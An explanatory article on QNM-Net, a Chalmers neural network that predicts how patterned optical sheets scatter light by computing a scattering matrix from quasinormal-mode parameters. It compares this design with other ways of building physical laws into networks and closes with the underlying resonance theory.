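# The Chalmers neural network with laws of physics built in

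## What the Chalmers network is and what it predicts

QNM-Net is a neural network that predicts how very small optical structures scatter light. It takes a description of a structure, such as the thickness of a transparent sheet and the shape of the holes in it. It outputs a table of numbers from which an engineer can calculate how much light of each frequency the structure reflects and lets through. Viktor Lilja, Albin Svärdsby, Timo Gahlmann and Philippe Tassin developed the network at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden. QNM is short for quasinormal mode, a natural oscillation of a structure that leaks or absorbs energy. QNM-Net builds its predictions from these oscillations.

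Press coverage introduced the network to general readers as a "super-brain", a term from Chalmers University of Technology's press release of 4 June 2026, *Physics-trained digital ‘super-brain’ speeds up technology development*. Three days later, Kowal (2026) described it to Polish readers as a machine that learns faster than any scientist, in *Cyfrowy supermózg poznał już prawa fizyki. Uczy się szybciej niż jakikolwiek naukowiec*. On 17 June, SciTechDaily published an edited version of the release as *This AI Learned the Laws of Physics and Could Accelerate Quantum Computing* (2026).

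The research predates the news coverage. *Inverse design of photonic-crystal-based microcavity resonators using physics-informed neural networks* (Lilja, 2024), a master's thesis that Tassin supervised, already combined physics and neural networks to design small optical resonators. *Injecting Physics Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Lilja, Svärdsby and colleagues, 2025), a two-page paper for a conference in Malaga, then used the name QNM-Net. *A general framework for knowledge integration in machine learning for electromagnetic scattering* (Lilja, Svärdsby and colleagues, 2025), a preprint released on 7 September 2025, presented the full method, with its theory and two demonstrations. The journal version (Lilja, Svärdsby and colleagues, 2026) appeared under the same title in *Laser & Photonics Reviews* on 17 March 2026. The code and data for the simpler demonstration are in a public repository,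 and the data for the harder one are available from the team on request.

QNM-Net is a specialised tool for optics. It cannot process language or reason about physics in general, such as falling bodies or chemical bonds. The "laws of physics" in the headlines are a formula for how resonating structures scatter electromagnetic waves. The formula guarantees that every prediction conserves energy and respects causality, meaning that a structure never responds to light before it arrives. A trained copy of the network is limited to the family of structures in its training data. The copy for perforated sheets, for example, takes exactly five numbers as input, and these cannot describe any other kind of structure. Lilja's comment in the press release that the trained network can examine "any structure at all" therefore holds only within that family.

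### Light in structures smaller than its wavelength

The perforated sheets in the Chalmers study work at frequencies of 170 to 210 terahertz, which is near-infrared light with a wavelength of roughly 1.4 to 1.8 micrometres. A spectacle lens is more than a thousand times thicker than that, so an optician can treat light passing through it as straight rays that bend at the surfaces. This approximation is no longer useful when the details of a structure are about as small as the wavelength, or smaller. Light then spreads around edges, and the waves from neighbouring holes overlap, reinforcing each other at some frequencies and cancelling at others. As a result, the structure's shape starts to matter as much as its material. Svärdsby (2026), in *Controlling light*, a doctoral thesis by one of the four authors, gives the natural example of some butterflies whose blue comes from a fine pattern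 on the wing. Engineers have been able to make optical patterns of this size since about the 1990s, and Svärdsby argues that many devices are now harder to design than to manufacture.

The laws that settle what the light does are Maxwell's equations, which date from the 1860s. There are four, and these two carry the wave:

∇ × E = −∂B/∂t

∇ × H = J + ∂D/∂t

Here E and D describe the electric field, B and H describe the magnetic field, and J is the electric current. A changing magnetic field produces an electric field that circulates around it, and a current or a changing electric field produces a circulating magnetic field. In a light wave, the two fields regenerate each other as they travel. The material affects the fields through the relation D = εE, where ε, the permittivity, measures how far the charges in the material shift when an electric field pulls on them. Given the value of ε at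 every point in a patterned sheet and the incoming light, the equations determine the fields.

Tassin, who teaches electromagnetism, says in the press release that he cannot tell a material's optical properties by looking at its structure, so someone has to solve the equations by computer for each new shape.

### Ports and the scattering matrix

A solution of Maxwell's equations gives the fields at every point in and around the structure, but a designer usually needs to know only what light goes in and what light comes out. A port is one channel by which light enters or leaves, such as one polarisation (the direction in which the electric field oscillates) on one side of the sheet. Two sides and two polarisations make four ports. If the pattern of holes looks the same after a quarter turn, light that arrives head-on behaves the same way in both polarisations, so two ports are enough.

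Take such a two-port sheet. Call the incoming waves on its two sides a₁ and a₂, and the outgoing waves b₁ and b₂. Each is a complex number, whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives its phase, the point in its cycle that the wave has reached. QNM-Net deals with linear structures, in which twice the light in means twice the light out and every frequency keeps to itself, so that the outgoing waves are simple weighted sums of the incoming ones:

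b₁ = S₁₁a₁ + S₁₂a₂

b₂ = S₂₁a₁ + S₂₂a₂

The four coefficients form the scattering matrix, S(ω), where ω is the frequency, or colour, of the light. The coefficients change with ω.

A wave's power is proportional to the square of its magnitude. When light enters only through port 1, the sheet reflects a fraction |S₁₁|² of the power (its reflectance) and transmits a fraction |S₂₁|² (its transmittance). Suppose that at some frequency S₁₁ = 0.6i and S₂₁ = 0.8. The sheet then reflects 36% of the light and transmits 64%, which add up to 100%, so it absorbs nothing. If S₂₁ were 0.7 instead, the sheet would transmit 49% and turn the remaining 15% into heat.

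People measure reflectance and transmittance, but a network that predicts S(ω) needs complex numbers because it also has to get the phases right, and phase determines how waves combine when they meet. If the same lossless sheet is symmetric, then S₂₂ = 0.6i and S₁₂ = 0.8 as well. When equally strong light shines on both sides, with the wave on side 2 a quarter of a cycle away from the one on side 1 (a₁ = 1, a₂ = i), the outgoing waves are b₁ = 1.4i and b₂ = 0.2. Their powers are the squared magnitudes, 1.96 and 0.04, so 98% of the light leaves through port 1. This result can't be calculated from the 36% reflectance and 64% transmittance alone.

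The entries of S(ω) mostly vary slowly with frequency, but they have some abrupt peaks and dips, which are resonances. A wine glass rings at a certain pitch when tapped, and the sound fades as the glass loses energy to the air. Light in a patterned sheet behaves similarly. At particular frequencies, the waves travelling back and forth inside the sheet fall into step, and the field builds up, then drains away through the ports or into the material. Physicists call this ringing a quasinormal mode, and it has a frequency and a decay rate. The faster a mode decays, the broader its feature in the spectrum. The Chalmers team computed each sheet's spectrum at 200 frequencies, which gives 200 complex values for every entry of the matrix, but when a single resonance shapes the curve, its frequency and decay rate account for most of that shape.

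### Why a network stands in for the simulation

The reliable way to find S(ω) is a full-wave simulation, which solves Maxwell's equations numerically for one structure. The program divides space into small cells and solves for the fields in all of them together. According to the press release, each data point takes between ten minutes and an hour.

That would be tolerable for checking a finished design, but designers mostly know what the light should do and need to find a structure that does it. The usual method is to try a candidate, see how far off it is, change it and try again. In the harder of the two Chalmers demonstrations, the repeating cell of a surface is divided into 100 by 100 pixels, each either material or gap. That allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

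Because the simulation is slow, the Chalmers researchers use a surrogate, a fast model that imitates it. Lilja says the trained network gives one answer in a millisecond, which on the figures above is at least 600,000 times faster. But the surrogate learns from examples that the simulation must first produce, and the release mentions up to 40,000 simulations for one network. Run one after another, these would take nine months at ten minutes each and more than four years at an hour each. Lilja says they take about a month, which is only possible because a supercomputer runs many of them at once.

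Whether training a network saves time depends on how often the designer will use it. According to *A Little Physics Improves AI Optical Design* in Optics and Photonics News, generating the data for a one-off design can take longer than doing the whole design with conventional simulation. Svärdsby similarly advises that a surrogate is easier to justify the more simulations a project would otherwise need. He adds that the user gives up certainty, but that this is seldom a problem in practice because the user can always run the slow simulation on the few final designs.

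The surrogate here is a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The formula consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums (one that replaces negative values with zero, for instance), and passes the results to the next layer. With random weights the output is useless, so training adjusts them in many thousands of small steps. Each step runs the network on some designs for which the simulation has already supplied S(ω), measures the error, calculates which way each weight must move to reduce it, and moves the weight slightly that way.

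The S-MSE measures the network's error. It is the squared magnitude of the difference between the predicted and simulated values, averaged over all entries of the scattering matrix and all sampled frequencies. An S-MSE of 0.001 means that a predicted entry is typically off by about 0.03, where no entry can exceed 1 in magnitude. The reference values come from simulations rather than laboratory measurements, so an S-MSE of zero would mean perfect agreement with the solver.

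A network with enough weights can come close to memorising its training examples, so a low error on them doesn't show that it can predict new designs. Lilja and colleagues therefore trained on 80% of their perforated sheets and used the other 20% as validation data, to check the network on designs that play no part in adjusting the weights. Validation data become a less independent check over time, because researchers use them to choose between versions of a network and may end up with one that happens to suit those particular designs. The team therefore also kept a separate test set, and used it to see how the trained network's errors varied between designs.

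### One more step between the design and the answer

Everything so far applies to any surrogate in this field. Instead of predicting S(ω) directly from the design, as an ordinary surrogate does, the Chalmers network (QNM-Net) first predicts physics parameters and then calculates S(ω) from them.

The physics parameters are quantities from the theory of resonances, including each mode's frequency, its decay rate and how strongly it appears at each port. Training changes only the step that produces these parameters. The physics layer, a fixed formula with no weights, then computes S(ω) from them.

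The fixed formula makes QNM-Net's predictions obey certain physical laws even before training. An ordinary network with random weights may well predict a sheet that reflects more light than falls on it. QNM-Net with random weights will also predict the wrong spectrum, but one in which no energy is created and no effect precedes its cause. Like any other surrogate, it still has to learn from simulated examples how shapes relate to resonances, because the formula doesn't specify, for example, how a mode's frequency shifts when a hole gets wider.

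According to the press release, Lilja and colleagues built familiar physics equations into the network so that people could interpret its predictions. An ordinary neural network would return only a curve with a dip in it, while QNM-Net also returns the frequency and decay rate of the mode that causes the dip. The release says the team found only in testing that the network also needed less training data, about a tenth as much by the university's figure. Optics and Photonics News reports instead that the team expected this saving from the outset. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work. By the time the team wrote its paper, it could cite earlier networks from other groups that ended with a physics formula and needed less data.

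## Choosing where to put the physics in a neural network

A fixed formula at the end of the network is one of four places where researchers have put physical laws. The other three are the training examples, the error that training reduces, and the structure of the network's layers. The choice determines whether the trained network can still break the law. A penalty in the training error is a soft constraint, which discourages violations but can't rule them out. A hard constraint limits the calculation so that the answer obeys the law whatever the weights are.

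Researchers in this field call all of these approaches "physics-informed", but "physics-informed neural network" (PINN) often means only a network with a penalty term. Lilja and colleagues use "physics-informed" in the broad sense for QNM-Net, which has no penalty term.

### Physics in the training data

Engineers who train surrogates for cars, aircraft and ships have the same problem as the Chalmers team, on a larger scale. *GeoPT* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a set of airflow simulations for cars in which one example can take 61,000 processor-hours, or about seven years on a single core. However, thousands of computer models of car bodies are available online. The *GeoPT* team, from MIT and Tsinghua University, wanted a network to learn something useful from the shapes alone before any training on simulations, a step called pretraining.

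Wu and colleagues took the obvious approach of pretraining a network on shape alone. It learned to predict, for points around a car, the distance and direction to the nearest part of the surface. After further training on airflow simulations, it was less accurate than a network that had skipped the pretraining. This is probably because airflow depends on wind direction as well as shape. The front and back of a car can have similar shapes, so the pretrained network had learned to treat the space in front of the car and the space behind it as alike, even though air hits the front and leaves a wake behind the back.

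GeoPT adds motion to the exercise. A program scatters points around a shape and gives each one a random velocity v. Each point then moves in a straight line until it reaches the surface, where it sticks:

dx/dt = v outside the object, and dx/dt = 0 on its surface or inside it

The network receives the shape, the starting points and the velocities, and must predict each point's position relative to the surface at several moments along its path. This is far simpler than predicting real airflow, since the points don't push on each other and there is no pressure, but the network still has to relate the shape to a direction of travel. The examples are also quick to compute. Following 36,864 points around one shape takes about 0.2 seconds on 80 processor cores, so the team could make 1.35 million examples from some 10,000 shapes in about three days.

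After pretraining, the researchers trained the network on about 100 real simulations for each task, with the actual wind or water speed in place of the random velocities. It matched a network trained on the full set without pretraining while using 20% to 60% fewer simulations. The reduction was largest for ship hulls, which varied a lot in shape, and smaller for an aircraft whose only moving parts were small flaps on the wings. In the MIT news article *With a feel for physics, AI models simulate a wider range*, Shipps (2026) gives the result as up to 60 percent less data, but that figure counts only the computationally intensive simulations. If the synthetic examples are included, GeoPT trains on far more data than its competitors.

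This approach doesn't require knowing a formula for the answer, but it guarantees nothing. GeoPT's weights start from a better place, but later training can move them anywhere, and no step in the calculation prevents a prediction in which air disappears. A poor choice of pretraining also doesn't show in any single prediction. Wu and colleagues only discovered that their first attempt was harmful by comparing it with a network trained from scratch.

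It is hard to tell how much GeoPT would help with optics. It cut the average error from 0.097 to 0.090 when predicting the brightness of surfaces in a lit box containing a model rabbit, but that problem involves light bouncing between surfaces much larger than its wavelength, and has no resonances. Lilja and colleagues suggest another kind of pretraining as future work, in which the first part of QNM-Net would learn to compress and reconstruct pictures of structures. This would teach it about shapes but not waves, much like the version that failed for cars, so it would need the same comparison with a network trained from scratch.

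### Physics in the training error

A PINN has the law in its error function. The transport equation, one of the simplest equations for something that moves, shows how this works:

∂f/∂t − ∂f/∂x = 0

Here f(t, x) could be the height of a ripple at time t and position x along a line. The equation holds for any shape that moves left at a speed of one unit without changing. Suppose a researcher has measured the height at a few places and times and wants a network to predict the rest. Ordinary training makes the network match the measurements but doesn't constrain its predictions between them.

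To limit this freedom, the researcher picks many more points, at which there are no measurements, and calculates the left-hand side of the equation from the network's own output. The result is the residual, which is zero wherever the network obeys the law. Training then reduces a weighted sum. Its usual form appears in *A Physics-Informed Dual-Branch LSTM Network for UAV Position and Attitude Estimation*, a paper on tracking drones:

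L = L_data + λ_r L_res + λ_bc L_bc

L_data is the mismatch with the measurements, L_res is the average squared residual, and L_bc is the mismatch with what the researcher knows about the edges of the region. The researcher chooses λ_r and λ_bc, which set the penalty for each kind of violation.

This is easy to adopt because it works with any equation the researcher can write down and differentiate, the network can stay as it is, and the extra points require no simulations. In optics, the 2023 review *Recent Advances in Metasurface Design and Quantum Optics Applications with Machine Learning* describes a group that used the Helmholtz equation, which governs waves of a single frequency, to design one cylinder that could replace an array of them.

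The law holds only approximately, however, because the penalty is one term among several. Suppose d measures how far the network departs from the law, and noise in the measurements makes d = 0.1 the best fit to the data. If the penalty has weight λ, the total error is (d − 0.1)² + λd², which is smallest at d = 0.1/(1 + λ). The violation is 0.05 for λ = 1 and 0.001 for λ = 99, and no finite λ brings it to zero. Even with perfect measurements, training stops before the error reaches zero, and it evaluates the residual only at the chosen points.

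Making λ very large isn't a good solution. A flat ripple, with f the same everywhere, satisfies the transport equation exactly, so a heavy enough penalty may lead the network to produce something nearly flat, regardless of the measurements.

In *Dynami-CAL GraphNet*, Sharma and Fink (2025) add practical objections. PINNs take a lot of computation to train and are sensitive to their settings. Complicated systems also need many constraints at once; a walking human figure with nine body segments, for example, needs 17. The equations often simplify effects such as friction, and then the penalty pulls the network away from accurate data.

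A PINN's user can at least check for signs of failure by calculating the residual, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. DeGenaro, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Reconstruction of Exact Maxwell Dynamics from Sparse Data*, trained a PINN on Maxwell's equations to compare with their own method. On one test field, a set of waves spreading from a centre, its error was 87% without information about the edges of the region and 94% with it. A network that predicted no field at all would have an error of 100%. The residual was 0.06 to 0.07, compared with about 0.01 in successful runs, and the team concluded that the training had failed.

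A network that predicts only S(ω) can't use this method directly, because it has no electric or magnetic field to put into Maxwell's equations. A designer could instead penalise it for breaking a consequence of those equations. For a lossless sheet with two ports, the penalty might be the square of |S₁₁|² + |S₂₁|² − 1, which is zero when the reflected and transmitted light add up to 100% of the incoming light. But the network could still predict that a sheet gives out slightly more light than it receives, and a program searching for the most reflective sheet might well pick that one.

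### Physics in the structure of the network

Sharma and Fink, at the Swiss university EPFL, study colliding objects, such as grains in an industrial mixer. The usual tool is a graph neural network, which represents each object as a node and each interaction between two objects as an edge. When two spheres collide, Newton's third law requires the forces on them to be equal and opposite, so one gains exactly the momentum the other loses. An ordinary graph network has to learn this from examples. It might predict a momentum change of 1.00 for one sphere and −0.97 for the other, which creates 0.03 units of momentum. One such error is harmless, but a simulation repeats the step thousands of times, starting each prediction from the previous one, so the errors can build up.

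Their network, Dynami-CAL GraphNet, makes this error impossible. For each pair of spheres, it defines three perpendicular directions that all reverse if the spheres trade places. It also calculates three numbers from the spheres' speeds and spins, which stay the same if the spheres trade places. It multiplies each number by its direction and adds the results to get the force. If the numbers are 2, 0.5 and 0, and the directions are a, b and c, then the force on one sphere is 2a + 0.5b and on the other −2a − 0.5b. These cancel whatever the numbers are, so the network conserves momentum even before training.

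Spinning takes one more step, because spheres that rub against each other also start to turn. The network predicts equal and opposite changes in angular momentum, A, and one shared point x₀ where the force acts. It then finds the torque that spins a sphere at position r:

τ = A − (r − x₀) × F

The subtracted part is the angular momentum that goes into moving the sphere's centre. The rest makes the sphere spin, and the total for the pair stays constant.

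In the hardest test, Sharma and Fink trained the network on five simulations of 60 spheres in a stationary box, then applied it to 2,073 spheres in a rotating drum with curved walls. Over 16,000 steps it followed the reference simulation closely, including the changing slope of the heap, while a standard graph network became unstable early on. In a simpler test with two colliding spheres, the standard network failed to conserve momentum, and in one of its three trained copies the spheres gained energy. *New AI algorithm is designed to obey the laws of physics*, EPFL's announcement of the January 2026 journal version, says another benefit is that engineers can inspect the forces and torques the network calculates along the way.

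A hard constraint helps only if the law applies to the system. Sharma and Fink report that earlier networks built to conserve energy tend to do worse when friction or outside forces are present, unless the designer models those effects separately. Colliding grains lose mechanical energy as heat, so a network that must conserve it will get their motion wrong however much data it has. Requiring forces to be equal and opposite is safer because that law holds with or without friction. But the law doesn't determine how strong the forces are. The network still has to learn that from data, so it can conserve momentum perfectly and still predict the wrong bounce.

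Researchers can also combine a hard constraint with a soft one. In *Momentum-Conserving Graph Neural Networks for Deformable Objects*, Wang, Numerow and colleagues (2026) predict the stretching and bending impulses inside soft materials in a form that always conserves momentum. They train the network with an error function based on physics, so they need no simulated answers.

### A network made of solutions to Maxwell's equations

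DeGenaro and colleagues apply the structural approach to electromagnetism. In their network, FLASH-MAX, every neuron (one unit of a layer) is an exact solution of Maxwell's equations. Each neuron has a non-linear function, σ.

The transport equation again shows the idea. A neuron with the inputs t and x calculates

f(t, x) = σ(z₀t + z₁x + b)

where z₀, z₁ and b are adjustable. Differentiating by t brings out a factor z₀, and differentiating by x brings out a factor z₁, so

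∂f/∂t − ∂f/∂x = (z₀ − z₁) σ′(z₀t + z₁x + b)

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The right-hand side is zero everywhere if z₀ = z₁. So the designer can use a single weight for both inputs, and the neuron will satisfy the equation exactly whatever value training gives to that weight. The equation is linear, which means that any weighted sum of solutions is also a solution, and a whole layer of these neurons satisfies it too.

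Electromagnetic waves need three dimensions of space, and a neuron therefore has four weights: z₀ for time and z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the three directions. In empty space each component of the field obeys the wave equation, which contains second derivatives, so the weights now appear squared. In units where the speed of light is 1, the condition is

z₀² = z₁² + z₂² + z₃²

Training adjusts the weights z₁, z₂ and z₃ freely, and the network calculates z₀ from them. If they are 1, 2 and 2, for example, z₀ must be 3 or −3. This makes each neuron a wave with flat fronts that travels at exactly the speed of light.

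This condition isn't enough, since Maxwell's equations also fix how the electric and magnetic fields point relative to each other and to the direction of travel. FLASH-MAX multiplies each neuron by six numbers, three for each field, calculated from the weights by fixed formulas. For z₀ = 3 and the weights 1, 2 and 2, one of these formulas gives an electric field along (−2, −4, 5) and a magnetic field along (−6, 3, 0). Both fields are at right angles to the direction of travel, (1, 2, 2), as they must be in empty space, because 1×(−2) + 2×(−4) + 2×5 = 0 and 1×(−6) + 2×3 + 2×0 = 0.

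DeGenaro and colleagues proved that, despite the restriction, a network with enough neurons can come as close as desired to any solution of the equations in uniform, source-free space. They then tested it on reconstructing a whole field from its values at about 1,000 scattered points, and timed how long each method took to get within 5% of the true field. When all the points came from the starting moment, FLASH-MAX took 6.8 seconds for a set of plane waves and 3.2 seconds for a knotted field. The PINN, on the same type of graphics processor, took 119 and 90 seconds and needed about 10,000 points. FLASH-MAX also reached the 5% target for the spreading waves on which the PINN had failed. With 500 points and more training time, its error fell below 1% on all four test fields.

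The exact physics doesn't account for all of this. Another method in the comparison, S-EPGP, also satisfies Maxwell's equations exactly, yet it was about 25% off on the plane waves. DeGenaro and colleagues think it had too few building blocks to represent the field. Its residual was zero, so checking the residual, which can reveal errors in a PINN, would not have revealed this one. With a hard constraint, the only way to detect this kind of error is to compare the prediction with data.

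FLASH-MAX can't replace the simulations in the Chalmers project. Its weight condition assumes that light travels at the same speed everywhere, but in a perforated sheet the speed changes at the edge of every hole. The network would need a different condition in each material and a way to join the fields at the boundaries. It also leaves out electric charges and currents, and it learns only one field at a time. To reconstruct the field around a new structure, it would need measurements or simulated values from that structure and new training. A designer, however, wants predictions for thousands of structures that nobody has simulated yet.

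### Physics in a final layer

A final physics layer, such as the one in QNM-Net, calculates only the spectrum and not the field.

Blanchard-Dionne and Martin (2020), in *Teaching optics to a machine learning network*, used this approach at EPFL for a silver film 200 nanometres thick, with parallel slits cut through it. Two numbers describe the design: the distance from one slit to the next and the width of the slits. Blanchard-Dionne and Martin used five small networks, each of which predicts the four parameters of one resonance. Leaving out a constant that only converts units, the formula for a resonance is

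l(ω) = c e^(iφ) / (ω − ω₀ + iγ)

where ω₀ is the frequency of the resonance, γ is its loss, c is its strength and φ is its phase. The magnitude of l is largest at ω₀, where it equals c/γ. At a distance γ to either side, the squared magnitude has dropped to half, so a small γ gives a narrow peak. The last layer adds the five resonances and multiplies the sum by a background factor to get the transmission coefficient t(ω), the complex number that corresponds to S₂₁ for the Chalmers sheets. The phases allow the resonances to reinforce or cancel each other, which produces the lopsided peaks found in real spectra.

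The pair trained the network on 10,167 spectra of films with slits 200 to 400 nanometres apart. For new films within this range, the physics layer made a modest difference: the mean squared error was 0.00006 with it and 0.0001 without it. For films outside this range, with slits 400 to 550 nanometres apart, the error was 0.0016 with the layer and about 20 times higher, 0.031, without it. The physics layer helped there because the wavelength of the main resonance, one of the predicted parameters, grows in a straight line with the distance between the slits, and the network continued this line beyond its training data. The spectrum itself changes in a much more complicated way, and the ordinary network's predictions outside the training range had spurious bumps.

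Even with the physics layer, the network missed some small features at high frequencies. In the wider-spaced films, light can leave in additional directions. This effect was absent from the training data, and the network could not have inferred it from the trends it learned.

The formula also leaves out some physics, and a physics layer enforces only the laws in its formula. Blanchard-Dionne and Martin forced γ to be positive so that every resonance dies away instead of growing, but nothing limits the strength c. With c = 2γ for one resonance, negligible contributions from the others and a background factor of 1, the formula gives a transmission coefficient of magnitude 2 at the peak, which would mean that the film transmits four times as much light as falls on it. A network trained on good data will rarely predict anything so extreme.

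Two years later, a group at Duke University in the United States used a different formula for a grid of small silicon cylinders. Khatib, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Learning the Physics of All-Dielectric Metamaterials with Deep Lorentz Neural Networks*, treated the grid as if it were a uniform material. Their network predicts this material's permittivity and also its permeability, the corresponding quantity for magnetic fields. Both come from the Lorentz model, a nineteenth-century theory in which the charges in a material behave like weights on springs with friction. In its textbook form, each kind of spring adds a term to the permittivity:

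ω_p² / (ω₀² − ω² − iγω)

Here ω_p sets how strongly the charges respond, ω₀ is the frequency at which they naturally vibrate, and γ is the friction. A weight on a spring starts to move only after something pushes it, so a material described this way always satisfies causality.

The Lorentz network was difficult to train, Khatib says in Duke University's *Teaching Physics to AI Makes the Student a Master* (2022). Once it worked, it needed far fewer parameters and less training data than the group's earlier networks, although the article doesn't specify how much less data. To make the predictions accurate, the researchers had to adjust how the model treated a wave entering and leaving a cylinder. In doing so, they unexpectedly discovered that the two interactions differ slightly.

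Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used the idea to build a working device in *Physics‐Informed Inverse Design of Programmable Metasurfaces*. A metasurface is a surface whose pattern of tiny elements controls the waves that hit it. Theirs contains liquid crystal, which lets an electrical signal change how each element reflects. The physics layer uses coupled mode theory, which describes a resonance by the rates at which it exchanges energy with its surroundings. The team added terms for the waves that bounce back and forth inside the layer covering the device. A designer specifies only the operating frequency, the strength of the reflection, and how far the phase should shift between the two settings.

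The preprint *Physics-informed Inverse Design of Multi-bit Programmable Metasurfaces* (2024) describes a design that shifts the phase by about 300 degrees at 465 gigahertz, a frequency some 400 times lower than in the Chalmers study, with a reflection amplitude above 90%. The team also built a surface that can steer a beam by up to 68 degrees. They compared 500 designs from their network with 500 from a similar network without the physics layer, and the errors were much smaller with the layer. The device performed slightly worse than its design. Its measured reflection amplitude was about 0.7 at 467 gigahertz, while the target was at least 0.8 at 462 gigahertz. The team suspects that the metal and the liquid crystal absorbed more than the simulation assumed. A physics layer can't correct this kind of error, because the network learns from the simulation.

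Some problems have no compact formula to put in the last layer. For these, Pestourie and colleagues (2023) developed physics-enhanced deep surrogates, which use a crude numerical solver instead. The network converts the design into a coarse version, the solver quickly calculates how that version behaves, and training adjusts the network until the result matches an accurate simulation of the original design. The drawback is that every prediction includes a small simulation.

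### Training before the formula or through it

A physics layer needs the right parameters, but a full-wave simulation supplies only the spectrum. One solution is to fit the formula to each simulated spectrum, then train the network to predict the fitted parameters. Lilja and colleagues cite five earlier works that do this, the oldest from 2004. This approach keeps the training simple, and the researcher can check every fit before using it.

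The fits can be inconsistent. If two resonances lie close together, the fitting program may list them in opposite orders for two almost identical designs. The network then has to learn a jump that doesn't exist in the physics. The same parameter error can also matter much more for one resonance than for another. An error of 1 terahertz in ω₀ hardly changes a resonance that is 10 terahertz wide, but it shifts one that is 0.1 terahertz wide by ten times its width. A network trained on the parameters alone gets the same penalty in both cases.

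The alternative is to train through the formula, by comparing the spectrum it produces with the simulated one. To decide how to change a weight w, the computer uses the chain rule from calculus, where p stands for the physics parameters:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂S × ∂S/∂p × ∂p/∂w

The factors measure how the error depends on the spectrum, how the spectrum depends on the parameters, and how the parameters depend on the weight. In practice there are many parameters and frequencies, and the computer adds up their contributions. The middle factor comes from the physics formula, and automatic differentiation software calculates it without extra work from the researcher. Nobody has to know the correct parameters in advance. QNM-Net and the oscillator networks at EPFL are trained this way.

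Networks that take this approach can be hard to train. Part of the reason may be that if a network starts by placing a narrow resonance far from where it belongs, the error at the correct position gives very little indication of which way to move it. In the formula that Blanchard-Dionne and Martin used, the effect of a small change in ω₀ is proportional to 1/(ω − ω₀ + iγ)², so its magnitude is about 100 times smaller at a distance of 10γ from the resonance than at the centre. A good match with the spectrum also doesn't prove that the parameters are the true ones, so researchers who want to use them have to check them separately.

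### Why the Chalmers team needed a new layer

The physics layers in the earlier Duke and Xu networks worked, but Lilja and colleagues objected that their formulas suit only particular kinds of device. A formula for a cover layer over liquid crystal, for instance, doesn't apply to a sheet that has neither, so someone with a new kind of structure would have to work out a new formula before training a network.

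The EPFL formula is more flexible, since a sum of enough resonances can approximate almost any spectrum. But Lilja and colleagues point out that it has no formal theory behind it, which makes its parameters hard to interpret. In Blanchard-Dionne and Martin's example, two of the five resonances correspond to real ones in the film, while the other three are broad curves that help fit the background. An engineer who wants to know how the film resonates has to work out which resonances are real.

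The Chalmers team based its layer on the theory of quasinormal modes, which relates the resonances of a structure to its scattering matrix, and chose a version of the formula that conserves energy even with only a few modes. The theory covers any linear structure, with any number of ports and resonances. The designer can add other known properties of a structure, such as a symmetry or the absence of absorption, as further hard constraints. Lilja and colleagues expect QNM-Net to be about as accurate as the earlier physics layers and to need about as little data, though they didn't test it against them directly. They recommend it for structures whose spectra can be described accurately by a set of resonances.

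## Writing the physics as a formula the network must use

The physics layer of QNM-Net is one equation from the theory of quasinormal modes, which physicists developed independently of neural networks. Most of what the Chalmers team can guarantee about the network's predictions follows from that earlier theory, as do some easily missed conditions on those guarantees.

### Light that rings and leaks

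In *Rigorous electromagnetic quasinormal-mode method made easy for users*, Wu and Lalanne (2026) define quasinormal modes as solutions of Maxwell's equations without a source, meaning that no laser shines on the structure and no current drives it. Any light outside the structure travels away from it. Under these conditions the field is zero at almost every frequency, but at a few special ones the structure can hold a mode, a pattern of light that keeps its shape while it fades.

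Suppose the whole field varies in time as e^(iω̃t), a number whose angle advances steadily. Taking the rate of change then amounts to multiplying by iω̃, and the two Maxwell equations that carry the wave become

∇ × E = −iω̃μH

∇ × H = iω̃εE

where μ is the permeability, the magnetic counterpart of the permittivity ε. Energy leaves the structure and none comes in, so the field has to die away. An ordinary real frequency can't describe that, because it stands for an oscillation that goes on forever. The solutions therefore have complex frequencies, ω̃ = ω₀ + iγ, and putting this into the exponential shows what the two parts do:

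e^(iω̃t) = e^(iω₀t) × e^(−γt)

The real part ω₀ is the frequency of the oscillation, and γ is the rate at which the field decays. Energy is proportional to the square of the field, so it falls as e^(−2γt). A mode with ω₀/2π = 190 terahertz and γ/2π = 0.5 terahertz loses 63% of its energy in about 0.16 picoseconds, or about 30 oscillations.

Because a mode's frequency is complex, its field far from the structure gets stronger with distance, in proportion to e^(γr/c), where r is the distance and c is the speed of light. Light farther out left earlier, when the mode was stronger. A pure mode has no starting time, so its field grows without limit. Real light starts at some moment and has a front, so its field stays finite, but for decades the growth made it hard to say how large a mode is. Wu and Lalanne recount that an incorrect way of determining the size persisted in optics long after its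 inventors had pointed out its limits. The equation in QNM-Net avoids the problem because it depends only on how a mode's light divides between the ports.

A mode loses energy in two ways, so Lilja and colleagues split its decay rate:

γ = γ_r + γ_nr

The radiative part γ_r comes from light escaping through the ports, and the non-radiative part γ_nr comes mostly from absorption. A researcher can find γ_nr for a known structure by calculating the mode twice, with and without absorption in the material, and comparing the decay rates.

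Anyone who wants to repeat the work needs to check the sign convention, because Lilja and colleagues mix two. Some physicists write a wave as e^(iωt) and others as e^(−iωt), and switching between them replaces S(ω) by its complex conjugate. Lilja and colleagues' Maxwell equations and delay factors fit e^(−iωt), but their positive decay rates describe fading only with e^(iωt). The formulas here use e^(iωt), so a fading mode has the frequency ω₀ + iγ. The EPFL formula for the silver film uses the other convention, so its resonance is at ω₀ − iγ. Incoming waves are written s⁺ and outgoing waves s⁻, with s⁻ = S(ω)s⁺.

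### From the modes to the scattering matrix

Start with one mode and let u be its amplitude. Left alone, it rings and fades. Incoming light drives it, by an amount k₁ for each unit of light at port 1 and k₂ at port 2:

du/dt = iω̃u + k₁s₁⁺ + k₂s₂⁺

The outgoing light has two sources. Some of the incoming light passes through or bounces off without exciting the mode, which the matrix C describes. The mode adds its own radiation, with amplitude d₁ at port 1 and d₂ at port 2:

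s⁻ = Cs⁺ + ud

If the incoming light has a steady frequency ω, then du/dt is iωu, and the equation for u gives

u = (k₁s₁⁺ + k₂s₂⁺) / (iω − iω̃)

The denominator is i(ω − ω₀) + γ, so the mode produces a peak at ω₀, like those in the EPFL formula. Substituting u into the equation for s⁻ gives S(ω) for one mode, and additional modes add terms of the same kind.

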